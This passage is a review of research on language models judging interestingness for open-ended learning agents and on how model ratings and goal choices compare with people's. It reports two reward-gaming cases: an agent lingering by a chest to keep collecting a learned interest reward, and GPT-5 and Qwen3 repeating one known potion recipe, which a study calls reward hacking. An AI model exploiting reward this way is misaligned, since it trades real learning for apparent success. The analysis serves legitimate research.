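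On the original Crafter tasks, where the only repeats were numerical, the embedding filter did not differ significantly from the language model on any measure. It did significantly worse when compound tasks were added. Because "collect wood and stone" is longer than "collect wood", the filter treats it as a bigger change from that task than "collect coal", which is more useful to learn next. The main Crafter result therefore requires only a measure of how similar two phrases are. Handling the compound tasks requires some reasoning about what the agent would gain, although this is still reasoning about redundancy.

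GPT-3 made a mistake in the second experiment, which used synonyms. Zhang and colleagues gave each verb five alternatives, so that "gather wood" and "harvest wood" had the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 classified gathering wood as nothing new for an agent that could already collect it, as most people would. This was wrong because the agent had no knowledge of English. It received its task as a bare set of words and had to discover through practice that the two phrases mean the same thing.

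When the model labelled the synonyms boring, agents learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 they learned with learning progress alone. With the oracle, which counted synonyms of interesting tasks as interesting, they learned 389. Zhang and colleagues then told the model in the prompt that the agent has no prior knowledge of language and sees synonyms as completely different tasks. The model changed its labels, and the agents learned 393 tasks.

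This illustrates Herrmann and Schmidhuber's complaint that what would teach a person something is a poor guide to what would teach a particular machine. The model's first answer probably agreed with human judgment but was wrong about the agent. The error was easy to fix, but the researchers noticed it only because they had an oracle to compare with. Without one, the only sign would have been that agents learned less than they might have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model could catch such errors itself. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 revised their labels when shown that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms.

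### When the model invents the tasks

The kitchen experiment has no fixed list of tasks, which brings it closer to what an open-ended system needs. GPT-4 sees which tasks the agent does well and which it has tried and failed at, then proposes three new ones. It also writes each task as a sequence of states that a program can check, such as an apple being in the agent's hand and then no longer being there.

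This prompt had no worked examples, so the model couldn't copy the researchers' answers. But it did define interesting tasks, roughly as those that are novel, diverse, different enough from what the agent can do, and at least worth learning.

Agents learned 13 tasks this way, against 2 for the learning-progress baseline, but the baseline got its new tasks from a random generator that combined up to ten kitchen states. One such task was to break an egg, leave a potato in the sink and slice some bread. Learning progress can choose the best of the available tasks, but it helps little when nearly all of them are hopeless.

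GPT-4 was told to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. The whole difference between the groups could come from its knowing which tasks are easier, for example that picking up a knife is easier than the egg task. To isolate the effect of interest, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a third group of agents, for which GPT-4 was asked only for learnable tasks. They also tested each method only on tasks that method had produced, which favours whichever method produces easier tasks.

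A sample of GPT-4's output suggests that its choices depended in large part on learnability. The agent can already find an apple, a knife and a potato. GPT-4 recommends slicing the potato, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. The third suggestion is sensible for a beginner, but by the standards of the Crafter examples it only repeats the task of finding an object, which the agent can already do with three others.

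A later test used goals that neither the model nor the random generator had chosen. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) reran OMNI in AI2-THOR with a newer language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and scored the agents on 98 achievements defined by people. OMNI's median success rate was 0%, against 66.7% for their own system. Their system also uses a foundation model to judge novelty, so its lead isn't evidence against using a model for such judgments. It builds each new skill on ones the agent already has, and leads the agent through the earlier steps so that the agent has to learn only the new part. Apparently, picking good tasks was not enough when the agent had no efficient way to learn them.

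### Tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the successor to OMNI, includes the third group of agents that the kitchen experiment lacked. Language models write whole environments in Python for a small robot that can drive, turn and jump in a physics simulator. One model describes a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, then writes the code for the bridge, the reward and the conditions for success.

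The system keeps an archive of every task it has tried, including failures. To invent a new task, it picks an archived one at random and retrieves up to five similar tasks that robots learned and five that they failed. A language model must then propose a new task that is learnable and interesting. This model is given only a small part of the archive, so a second model compares the proposal with the ten most similar archived tasks and can reject it. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then checks the literature.

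The second check is lenient, because its prompt allows a task to pass if it is novel, surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful according to humans. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected only one. If the model's sense of what is interesting made much difference in that run, it did so mainly when the model was generating tasks.

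The control version left the request for interesting tasks out of the first prompt and skipped the second check. The model still saw the archive and tried to propose learnable tasks. The two measures used to compare the versions support rather different conclusions.

The diversity measure embeds each task's description and code, projects the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, divides the map into a grid and counts the occupied squares, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of what is interesting. The full system filled more squares than the control in long runs without training, in which the program treated every task as one the robot could learn. Each version had only three runs. Even if all three runs of one version beat all three of the other, the exact form of the paper's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, so any lower value must come from an approximation or from using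 more than one figure per run. In shorter runs with training, the differences in diversity were in the same direction but not always significant.

The result is still plausible, because a model instructed to propose something new will produce more variety than one without that instruction. But variety in wording and code is close to what novelty search rewards, and trivial variations can score well on that measure.

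Faldor and colleagues measure progress with an extended version of an older count called ANNECS, the number of environments a system has created and solved, excluding those that were too easy or too hard. They added a third condition, that a foundation model must judge the task interesting given the tasks already solved. The full system clearly beat the control on this count over five runs with real training.

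That result is circular as evidence about interest. A foundation model scored both systems on how interesting their tasks were, but only one system had instructions to produce tasks that a foundation model would call interesting, so it was almost certain to score higher.

However, Faldor and colleagues also report the older count, which doesn't include a judgement of interest, and the full system won on that too. Its two counts were identical, because the model judged every task the robots had learned to be interesting. The win on the older count is the best evidence in the paper that asking for interesting tasks helps, since the robots solved more environments of suitable difficulty. It doesn't show which part of the request mattered, because the prompt explains "interesting" as novel, useful or creative, and the control removes all of this at once. Perhaps a plain instruction not to repeat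 earlier tasks would have worked as well.

Training on earlier tasks helped robots learn later ones. Robots that began each new task with the skills of a robot trained on the most similar earlier task had a median success rate of 63%, compared with 37% for robots that learned the same tasks from scratch. This supports building a curriculum from related tasks, although a curriculum chosen without any judgments of interest might also provide useful starting points.

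In another trial, they removed learnability from the prompt but kept interestingness, and the robots learned nothing. This was a single run, and the prompt also gained an instruction to design rich environments with many diverse objects and terrains, which probably made the tasks harder. Still, a model asked only for tasks that are novel and fun to watch seems able to invent ones that no beginner could learn.

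The paper also reports a study in which 50 people watched videos of the robot and said whether it had completed its task. Agreement between their answers and those of the program that checks for success was 72.7%. The participants were not asked whether the tasks were interesting, so this figure does not measure agreement about interest.

### Other systems with the judgment taken out

Experiments on exploration within a single task can remove the model's judgment more cleanly. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) builds on Go-Explore, an earlier method that saves promising situations in an archive and returns to them to explore further. Go-Explore used hand-written rules to choose the situations. In the new version, GPT-4 picks the most promising saved situation, chooses what to do from there, and decides whether each new situation is "interestingly new" enough to save.

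They then removed these decisions one at a time. They replaced the model's choice of situation or action with a random choice, and saved everything instead of using its filter. The table shows how often each version succeeded over 25 runs in two of their test worlds: the BabyAI task of putting one object next to another, and a text-based cooking game.

| Version | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|
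| Model makes all three decisions | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of situation | 48% | 76% |
| No filter on what to save | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 24% | 0% |

The judgments about which situations are promising or new clearly help, although with 25 runs the uncertainty is large, up to 20 percentage points either way. Choosing sensible actions matters more. In a third test, an arithmetic puzzle only three moves long, removing either judgment lowered performance by less than 10 points.

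"Promising" has a narrower meaning here than in OMNI. Each task has a goal, and the prompt describes a promising situation as one likely to lead to a solution or to more new situations. A model can do well by recognising that a locked door matters when the goal is behind it. Closeness to the goal is usually a good guide in small puzzles like these, though Stanley and Lehman argued in their work on stepping stones that it is often a bad one.

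The filter may also help by keeping the archive short. Without it, the BabyAI archive grew about eight times larger, and GPT-4 has to read the archive to choose from it. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from giving GPT-4 a long, cluttered list. A filter that discarded the same number of situations at random would have separated the two explanations.

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, showed GPT-4 pairs of images from a simulated world and asked which was more interesting. They used its answers to train a small network that scores any image, and gave the exploring agent this score as a reward. The agent received a second reward for reaching situations whose outcome it could not yet predict. This second reward counted for more once the agent reached something interesting, so the agent would, for example, go to a key and then try things out there. The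 researchers also tested the method with each reward removed in turn.

Without the interest reward, the agent was guided only by uncertainty, and it picked up keys, opened doors and reached chests less often in two dungeon games. At a simulated desk, a robot arm guided only by uncertainty mostly stretched itself out, while the arm with both rewards interacted more with most of the objects.

In one game, the agent without the uncertainty reward had to carry a key to a chest and open it, but it hovered by the chest and seldom opened it. GPT-4's preferences had given a high score to standing beside the chest with the key, and opening the chest ended the episode. The judgment that a chest and a key are interesting was sound, but because the agent could collect the reward repeatedly, it had a reason to wait beside the chest. Zhang and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure, in which Goodhart's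 law applies to a model of interestingness.

Sancaktar and colleagues also tested whether the exploration was useful afterwards, by using what each agent had learned about how its dungeon worked to train a new agent on the actual goal. Agents that started from exploration with both rewards learned the goal faster than agents that started from exploration with uncertainty alone. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing fruitfulness, because GPT-4 made its judgments first and the benefit appeared later, on a task the explorer had never been given. However, the task was to use a key on a door or a chest, which almost anyone would guess on seeing the room. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 knows what keys are for, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could also identify the useful object in a world with unfamiliar rules.

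When the only problem is repetition, methods that need less computation than a language model still do well. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs to improve them. In a test on packing circles, the system improved substantially when it used embeddings to reject any new program whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.95. Adding a language model to judge whether each program was really new helped only marginally more. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with numerical repeats in Crafter, where the language model had an advantage only when compound tasks were added.

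Designers also need to trust the model less when they can measure something directly. In CODE-SHARP, a foundation model selects proposed skills that look correct, feasible and novel, and the system then trains a copy of the agent on each one. It keeps a skill only if the agent's success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points, and otherwise records it as a failed proposal. This test catches the model's mistakes about what the agent can learn, but the system still relies on the model to filter out skills that are learnable but dull.

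Bornemann and colleagues justify relying on a foundation model by citing OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as evidence that such models are effective proxies for human judgments of interestingness, but neither of those projects had collected any judgments from people.

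## Model and human ratings of interestingness compared

Having a model and people rate the same things is the most direct test of whether the model shares people's sense of what is interesting. Researchers have done this with mathematics problems, board games and photographs.

### Agreement on average ratings

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers asked people to join only if they found mathematics problems interesting. Each person thought about each of ten problems for at least a minute, then rated its interest and difficulty separately from 0 to 100.

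Most of the problems came from American school competitions. Examples are finding the value of 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101 and finding the tenth number when counting down from 100 in sevens. Mishra and colleagues wrote a variant of each of eight such problems, for example by changing the tenth number to the fifth, and each person saw only one of the two versions. Everyone also rated two control problems, a hard system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", which brought the total to 18. They threw out the ratings of anyone who gave the addition more than 90 for interest.

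They then gave 12 language models nearly the same instructions and collected 20 ratings of each problem from each model. For each model, they calculated the squared correlation between its average ratings of the problems and people's average ratings. This number, from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in people's averages that a straight-line prediction from the model's averages accounts for. It ignores the overall level, so a model that rates every problem 30 points higher than people do can still score 1. The 12 models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78.

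To estimate the noise ceiling, Mishra and colleagues repeatedly split the people at random into two groups and compared the groups' averages in the same way. The squared correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87. The best models therefore seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another. But an average over half the people is noisier than an average over all of them, and the models had the easier job of predicting the full average. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, allows for this:

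$$r = \sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85 \qquad \frac{2r}{1 + r} \approx 0.92$$

A perfect predictor of the group's opinion could thus be expected to reach about 0.92. A score of 0.78 is still good.

With only 18 problems, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.91 for the squared correlation of 0.78, and 0.11 to 0.77 for the squared correlation of 0.48. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because eight of the problems are near copies of eight others.

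The addition problem, 28 + 13, probably raises the models' agreement with people too. If a model's ratings and people's ratings had a squared correlation of 0.36 over 17 problems, and both placed an eighteenth problem three standard deviations below the average of the others, the squared correlation over all 18 would rise to 0.54. Some of the reported agreement may therefore come from recognizing that 28 + 13 is dull, which requires very little sense of what people find interesting.

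The Mistral family, which includes Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, came closest to people's ratings of interest. Most models in that family matched people's ratings of difficulty poorly. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did comparatively badly on both.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang et al., 2025) used a much larger set of 121 board games. All are variants of noughts and crosses with different boards and rules, and most were new to the people who rated them. About 20 people rated how much fun each game would be, from 0 to 100, before playing it. Models that gave a number straight away matched people's average ratings poorly. Models that reasoned first generally did better, but unevenly, and a more advanced model was not reliably closer to the human ratings than an older one.

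Photographs were harder to compare. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, showed people and models 1,000 photographs from Flickr, one at a time, and asked "Is this image interesting?" Llama 3.2 agreed with people on 97% of the photographs, but this is weak evidence that they judge interestingness alike, because both answered yes to nearly all of them.

Abdullahu and Grabner then arranged the photographs in 2,500 pairs and asked five people which of each pair was more interesting. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 66.2% of pairs, and on 73.8% of the pairs where at least four of the five people had agreed. However, in 36% of all pairs GPT-4o picked whichever photograph came second, even after Abdullahu and Grabner swapped them, and they left those pairs out. If they had counted them as coin tosses, the overall agreement would have been

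$$0.64 \times 66.2\% + 0.36 \times 50\% \approx 60\%$$

People didn't agree much with each other either. At least four of the five made the same choice on 56.3% of pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

### Simple formulas do about as well

On the pairs where people agreed, choosing the photograph with more Flickr comments matched their choice 68.0% of the time, not far below GPT-4o's 73.8%. Simple measures also come close to people's judgments in the other fields.

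The human ratings of the board games came from an experiment with 246 people that many of the same researchers describe in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They also wrote a program that plays each game against itself a few times, looking only one move ahead. It uses these matches to estimate how balanced the game is, how much a player gains by thinking instead of moving at random, and how long the game lasts. A formula combining the three estimates had a squared correlation of 0.57 with people's average fun ratings. The ratings from two random halves of the participants had a squared correlation of 0.60 with each other.

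Gangloff scored theorems in a similar way, using a weighted sum of measurements such as the length of the proof compared with the statement and the number of earlier results it builds on. When one theorem in a pair had been singled out by mathematicians and the other had not, this sum ranked the singled-out theorem higher 78 to 83% of the time, slightly more often than the language-model judge did from the statement alone. When the judge also saw the proof, the two did about equally well, except on curated lists of famous theorems, where the judge did better.

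These formulas had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to people's ratings or choices, while the language models received no examples. Each formula also works for only one kind of thing. Still, the formulas weaken the argument that people can't write down what they find interesting. In a narrow field with enough human judgments to fit, a formula can come fairly close to matching them, though Goodhart's law still applies.

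### The spread of opinion

An average rating can hide a lot of disagreement. If five people rate a problem 20 and five rate it 80, a model that answers 50 every time matches their average exactly, even though none of them gave that rating.

Mishra and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. In the example it is 30. The table gives some of their results for the 18 problems. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was 1.0 unless the table gives another value.

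| Ratings compared | Average distance, in points |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the people | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B and people | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B at temperature 0.3 and people | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 and people | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 and people | 21.2 |
| o3 and people | 21.9 |
| Pool of GPT-5 and o3, and people | 20.6 |
| Pool of three Mistral models and o3, and people | 9.1 |

Mistral 7B was the only single model whose uncertainty interval overlapped the interval for people. A large distance doesn't by itself prove that a model's ratings are too narrow, because ratings that are all too high or too low would also increase the distance. Post-training may have narrowed the models' answers, but every model in the comparison had gone through it, so the comparison can't show how much.

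Mistral 7B's good result depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, its distance from the human ratings rose to 19.0, and DeepSeek R1 was then the closest at 17.5. Randomness in one model's answers is a strange substitute for disagreement between people, who may differ because they know different things or enjoy different kinds of problem.

Pooling the ratings of several models worked better. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more of the 12 models, and the best was the pool of three Mistral models and o3. When they chose the pool on some of the problems and tested it on the others, the distance stayed at about 9.1, so the result was not just luck from trying so many pools. Pooling GPT-5 and o3 did no better than expected from their individual results, presumably because they give similar ratings. The human figure comes from smaller groups, which differ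 more by chance, so the pool's 9.1 does not show that it resembles people more closely than people resemble each other.

Even if a pool of models matches the spread of human ratings, no model in it rates the way any particular person does. Choosing the pool also required human ratings, so a designer without them would not know which models to combine.

A designer who wants tasks that most people would call worthwhile needs only the average rating, but one who shares Stanley and Lehman's interest in ideas that divide experts also needs the spread. A judge that gives 50 to everything in the middle can't distinguish a problem that everybody finds so-so from one that half the people love. In at least one of the board games, people's ratings of fun formed two separate peaks, and GPT-5 was one of the few models that captured this.

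Abdullahu and Grabner tested whether GPT-4o would give a variety of opinions if asked to answer as different people. They told it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. With stereotyped pictures, such as a blue car and a pink flower, its answers changed according to the stereotype. With everyday photographs, all eight descriptions produced identical choices on the 116 pairs that remained after the check for order. That check tends to keep the clearest choices, where a description would have had least effect, but finding no effect at all is still discouraging.

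### Different reasons

A model can give the same rating as a person for a different reason, and their ratings may then differ on new cases. Mishra and colleagues found signs of this: ratings of interest followed ratings of difficulty more closely in most models than in the average person. The squared correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.47 across people, with wide variation. It was 0.96 for o3, between 0.90 and 0.93 for three other reasoning models, 0.86 for GPT-5, and above 0.8 for most of the remaining models. Mistral 7B, at 0.41, was closest to the human average.

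The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each person's figure rests on single ratings of ten problems, while the models' figures appear to use averages of many answers, and averaging removes noise that weakens correlations. But the gap is large, and it matters for an open-ended system such as OMNI, which already measures how well its agent does at each task. If a model's ratings of interestingness mostly reflect difficulty, they add little to those measurements and don't help identify tasks that are hard but pointless.

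Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The competitors used a four-point scale to rate the importance of 11 things that might make a problem interesting, such as a surprising result or an elegant solution. Their answers to each question covered the whole scale. Each model answered the same questions 50 times, and all but Mistral 7B and a larger Mistral model used only one or two of the four levels for each question.

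The competitors also rated some actual Olympiad problems. They most often said a problem was interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, its solution was elegant, or it needed no sophisticated techniques. Most of these problems received only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings problem by problem. And the factors a model lists as important in general may have little to do with what changes its ratings.

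The models' written reasoning in the games study gives some idea of how they reach a rating. Collins and colleagues had o3 identify the topics in these texts. Challenge and strategy came up in nearly all of them. People's ratings of fun depended on whether the game was balanced, but the share of texts that covered balance ranged from 48% for Llama 3.1 70B to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

DeepSeek R1 compared the game with a familiar one in 98.5% of its reasoning about fun, but worked through actual moves in only 10.8%. Such comparisons can mislead the model. For a game on a board four squares high and nine wide, it drew on Connect 4 and reasoned about how high players could stack their pieces. The rules it was given don't include stacking, and players may put a piece on any empty square.

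Attractiveness also seems to influence GPT-4o's choices of photographs more than it influences people's. On the pairs where people agreed, GPT-4o's choices matched those of a beauty-scoring program 75.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for people's choices. Vibrant colours and action often appeared in its explanations, including those for some photographs that people never preferred.

### When the raters are wrong

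Ratings can show whether a model agrees with people, but not whether the people were right. In the games study, Collins and colleagues also asked people and models how each game was likely to end, a question that has a correct answer. They converted the replies to a scale from −1 (the first player is certain to lose) to 1 (the first player is certain to win). For 78 of the games, they could calculate or estimate the result of perfect play.

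People's estimates had a squared correlation of 0.62 with those results. Among OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 0.38 for GPT-4 when it reasoned first to 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. The models' agreement with people also rose up to o3, then fell with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more accurate.

One of the games uses a 4 × 4 board on which three in a row wins, except that the first player may not win on a diagonal. People rated it as roughly even, at −0.08, but the first player can always win by taking one of the four central squares and then another beside it in the same row or column. The second player's first move can spoil the row or the column, but not both, so the first player can get two in a row with both ends free. The second player can then block only one end. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rated the game 1.00, and would have been less accurate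 if it had agreed with people.

No such calculation is possible for fun or interest. Having people play the games and then rate them again would be a partial check, since it would show whether they can predict their own enjoyment.

Some raters also appear not to have looked very closely. Abdullahu and Grabner paid one cent per judgment, and many people explained their choices with a word such as "nice" or "good". In one pair, all five people preferred a bird to an insect, while GPT-4o consistently chose the insect. The insect was an intricate metal sculpture, and Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that people may not have noticed.

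GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model whose ratings these studies compared with people's. Stronger models have come out since, but they wouldn't necessarily agree with people more. The models whose ratings of mathematics problems were closest to people's were among the weakest, and in the games study, agreement with people eventually fell as accuracy increased.

### Problems that models wrote

Open-ended systems that invent their own tasks, such as OMNI-EPIC, need a judge of how interesting model-written tasks are. A model that agrees with people about school competition problems is useful as that judge only if it also agrees with them about those tasks.

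Mishra and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, o3 and a Qwen reasoning model for 30 interesting competition problems each, and removed 12 that made no sense or had no answer, all of them from Mistral 7B. Thirty new participants then rated 24 of the remaining problems, with 15 people rating each one. The participants didn't know that a model had written the problems.

People liked the problems reasonably well, with average ratings of 59 for Mistral 7B's, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, and no significant difference between them. Mistral 7B's own ratings had been closest to the spread of people's opinions and o3's the furthest from it, but this made no clear difference to how much people enjoyed the problems each model wrote.

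Models and people agreed much less about which of these problems were interesting than they did about the human-written ones. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with people's average ratings (r² = 0.11, compared with 0.48 to 0.78 on the human-written problems), which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). Models that agreed more with people about the human-written problems did not tend to agree more with them about these. Across models, the correlation between the two levels of agreement was −0.45, also not significant.

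These results are a serious warning for self-directed systems, but 24 problems are too few to be conclusive. With a sample this small, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with true values from about −0.08 to 0.65. The task was also harder, because all 24 problems came from models instructed to be interesting, so none was as easy to dismiss as 28 + 13. The average human ratings were noisy too. The lowest-rated problem averaged 43.5, with an interval from 29.6 to 57.5. Without a noise ceiling for this set, we can't tell how close the models came to the best possible score.

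There may also be a real difference between problems written by people and those written by models. When Mishra and colleagues mapped problems by the similarity of their wording and content, the two kinds mostly fell into separate regions. Features that indicate an interesting problem in one region may not do so in the other.

Some of the people's preferences are also hard to explain. One group gave an average of 75 to a problem by Mistral 7B that involves solving two routine pairs of simultaneous equations and finding a remainder. The same group gave an average of 56 to a problem about how many pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy 1/*x* + 1/*y* = 1/2023, which has a neat solution by factorising. The intervals overlap, so this may be chance. If it isn't, many mathematicians would probably agree with a model that rated the second problem higher.

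A much larger set of ratings, this time of research ideas, suggests weak but real agreement on model-written material. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had 110 research group leaders rate ideas that GPT-4 had written for them personally. GPT-4o then ranked 2,996 of the ideas by repeatedly choosing the more interesting of two. The ranking placed an idea rated 4 or 5 out of 5 above one rated lower 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, close to the result for the mathematics problems.

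Only one person rated each of those ideas, and a single rating is harder to predict than an average. Gu and Krenn also point out that a high rating means an idea deserves further thought, not that the rater would necessarily pursue it.

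## Model and human choices of goals compared

Someone who rates a problem 90 out of 100 for interest may never try to solve it. Choosing a goal means setting others aside for a while, which rating does not require. A system that sets its own tasks has to make such choices, so agreement with people's ratings may not be enough to make it explore as people do.

People can also give similar ratings but make different choices. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people guess which foods cartoon monsters liked. Three families of monsters had tastes that followed a rule, and the fourth family's tastes were random. One group could divide 250 turns among the families however they liked. The researchers told the other group to learn as much as possible for a test. Afterwards both groups gave similar ratings of how interesting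 the activities were, but the free group had spent 33% of its turns on the easiest family, compared with 21% for the group expecting a test.

The group expecting a test spent 37% of its turns on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. People, too, are subject to the noisy-television problem, which makes their choices a doubtful standard for an agent that is supposed to learn.

People also lose some information when they put their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The gap is small, and choosing lotteries is very different from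 being curious, but a model trained on text learns mostly from what people say, and most of what they choose to do in their free time is never written down.

### The potion game

The most direct comparison of goals is *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, by Molinaro, August and colleagues. They gave language models a game that Molinaro, Colas and colleagues had built to study people for *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The human players were 175 university students.

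The player is an alchemist with six possible goals. On each turn the player picks a goal, adds ingredients in some order, and sees whether the flask fills. Two goals are simple potions that each need two of four basic ingredients, such as mushrooms and a frog. The other four goals are two recipes for each of two further potions. One recipe uses all four basic ingredients in the right order, and the other uses two ready-made potions. The player can choose and order two of the four basic ingredients in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, and can order all four in 24 ways.

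For one of the two harder potions, the long recipe is the recipes of the two simple potions, one after the other, and the short recipe combines the two simple potions themselves. A player who notices this can work out an answer instead of guessing. The other harder potion can't be worked out this way.

The game starts with 12 practice turns, in which the program assigns each goal twice. The player then chooses goals freely for 144 turns, and filling a flask earns nothing. The game ends with a surprise test, in which the player has to make every potion four times without seeing the results. The test includes two new potions, whose recipes are the two halves of a long recipe that the player may have learned.

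The models played in text. Each prompt contained the rules, the goals and the result of every earlier turn, followed by the question "Which potion would you like to create?" Five models played 50 runs each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B (an open model) and Centaur, a language model further trained on people's behaviour in psychology experiments.

### How people chose

A methodical player might start with the yellow potion and try the ingredients in the order they appear on the screen: mushrooms and butterfly, mushrooms and horseshoe, mushrooms and frog. After several failures the flask fills, and the player moves on to the purple potion. Once the player knows all the recipes, they cycle through them, apparently to keep them in memory. Many of the students played roughly like this, though only some reached the last stage. On average they succeeded on 64% of the test turns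 for the six original goals and on 40% of the free turns, since they spent many of the free turns on recipes they hadn't found yet.

Ordinary learning progress can't explain why someone keeps working on a potion after eight failures, because it stays at zero until the first success. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues compare the situation to opening a combination lock, where each wrong combination leaves fewer to try. They propose that people keep track of what they call latent learning progress:

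$$LLP = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{recipes possible}}$$

A high value means that most of the search is still to come, despite the name. After the player has tried 9 of 12 possible recipes, the value is 0.25, and it drops to zero when the player finds the right one. A statistical model that combined this quantity with the player's success rate best described roughly 63% of the students, while one that used ordinary learning progress best described about 12%. The students tended to choose goals they had not mastered but were close to solving.

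They may not have been able to say so. *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (Baranes et al., 2014), a study of other games, found no correlation between how much players thought they had improved at a game and how often they chose it.

The students also differed widely from one another. The largest group, 75 people, succeeded on 59% of free turns, when they could choose a goal, and 86% of test turns. Another 39 switched often, learned little, and succeeded on only 27% of test turns. A group of eight kept repeating a few goals they could already achieve, and succeeded on 67% of free turns but only 46% of test turns.

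### How the models chose

GPT-5 took this last approach much further. In a typical run, it came across a two-ingredient recipe during practice and then made that potion on every one of the 144 free turns. In about half of its runs it never failed on a free turn, which it could only do by starting with a recipe it already knew. That is not hard to come by, since a player who guesses at random in practice, without repeating a failed recipe, finds at least one with probability

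$$1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{12}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{22}{24}\right)^2 \approx 0.60$$

GPT-5's median test score on the six original goals was 17%, or one in six, which is what a player who knows only one recipe would get.

The table gives averages for all the players. The last column shows how widely they spread their choices. It converts the entropy of the choices, the measure used in the study, into a number of goals:

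$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad N = e^H$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of free turns spent on goal *i*. *N* ranges from 1, for a player who used a single goal, to 6, for a player who used all six equally.

| Player | Success on free turns | Success at test | Turns repeating the previous goal | Goals in effective use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
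| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |

Qwen3 played much like GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one goal, but the goal it chose most often in every run was the first in the list. In about half of its runs, it never filled a flask on a free turn. It must have repeated failed recipes in those runs, because trying each possible recipe once would have found the right one within 24 turns. Centaur switched goals more than people did and learned little.

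Molinaro, August and colleagues call the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label seems a bit harsh, since the prompt never asked them to learn all the recipes. Still, the models learned almost nothing new from their choices over 144 turns of practice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, choosing easy goals and repeating its previous goal about as often as people did. It often cycled through the goals. It also learned more than people did, and nearly every run ended with a perfect score on the six original goals. It differed from people mainly in its lack of variety. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students.

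Some of the variety in the students' goals came from people who learned very little, some of whom were presumably confused or bored. Few designers would want a model to reproduce that variety. Molinaro, August and colleagues point out that matching human goal selection isn't always desirable. If the aim is to learn the recipes, Gemini's choices were better than the average person's.

### Other prompts and another game

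Changing the instructions made fairly little difference. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to reason for up to 100 words before each choice, its success rate rose to 99% on free turns but was still only 32% on the test. Qwen3 improved more, to 38% on the test, and spread its turns over the equivalent of about two goals. Telling the models to act as students earning course credit left GPT-5 and Qwen3 almost unchanged, but Gemini cycled through all six goals about ten times per run, compared with twice for real students.

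The researchers also tested a version that turned the potions into acrobatic moves and another that replaced the names with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket". Claude did much better with the acrobatics, succeeding on 45% of free turns, but it still chose the same goal almost every time. Shortening the models' record of earlier turns to make their memory more like a person's had little effect on which goals they chose.

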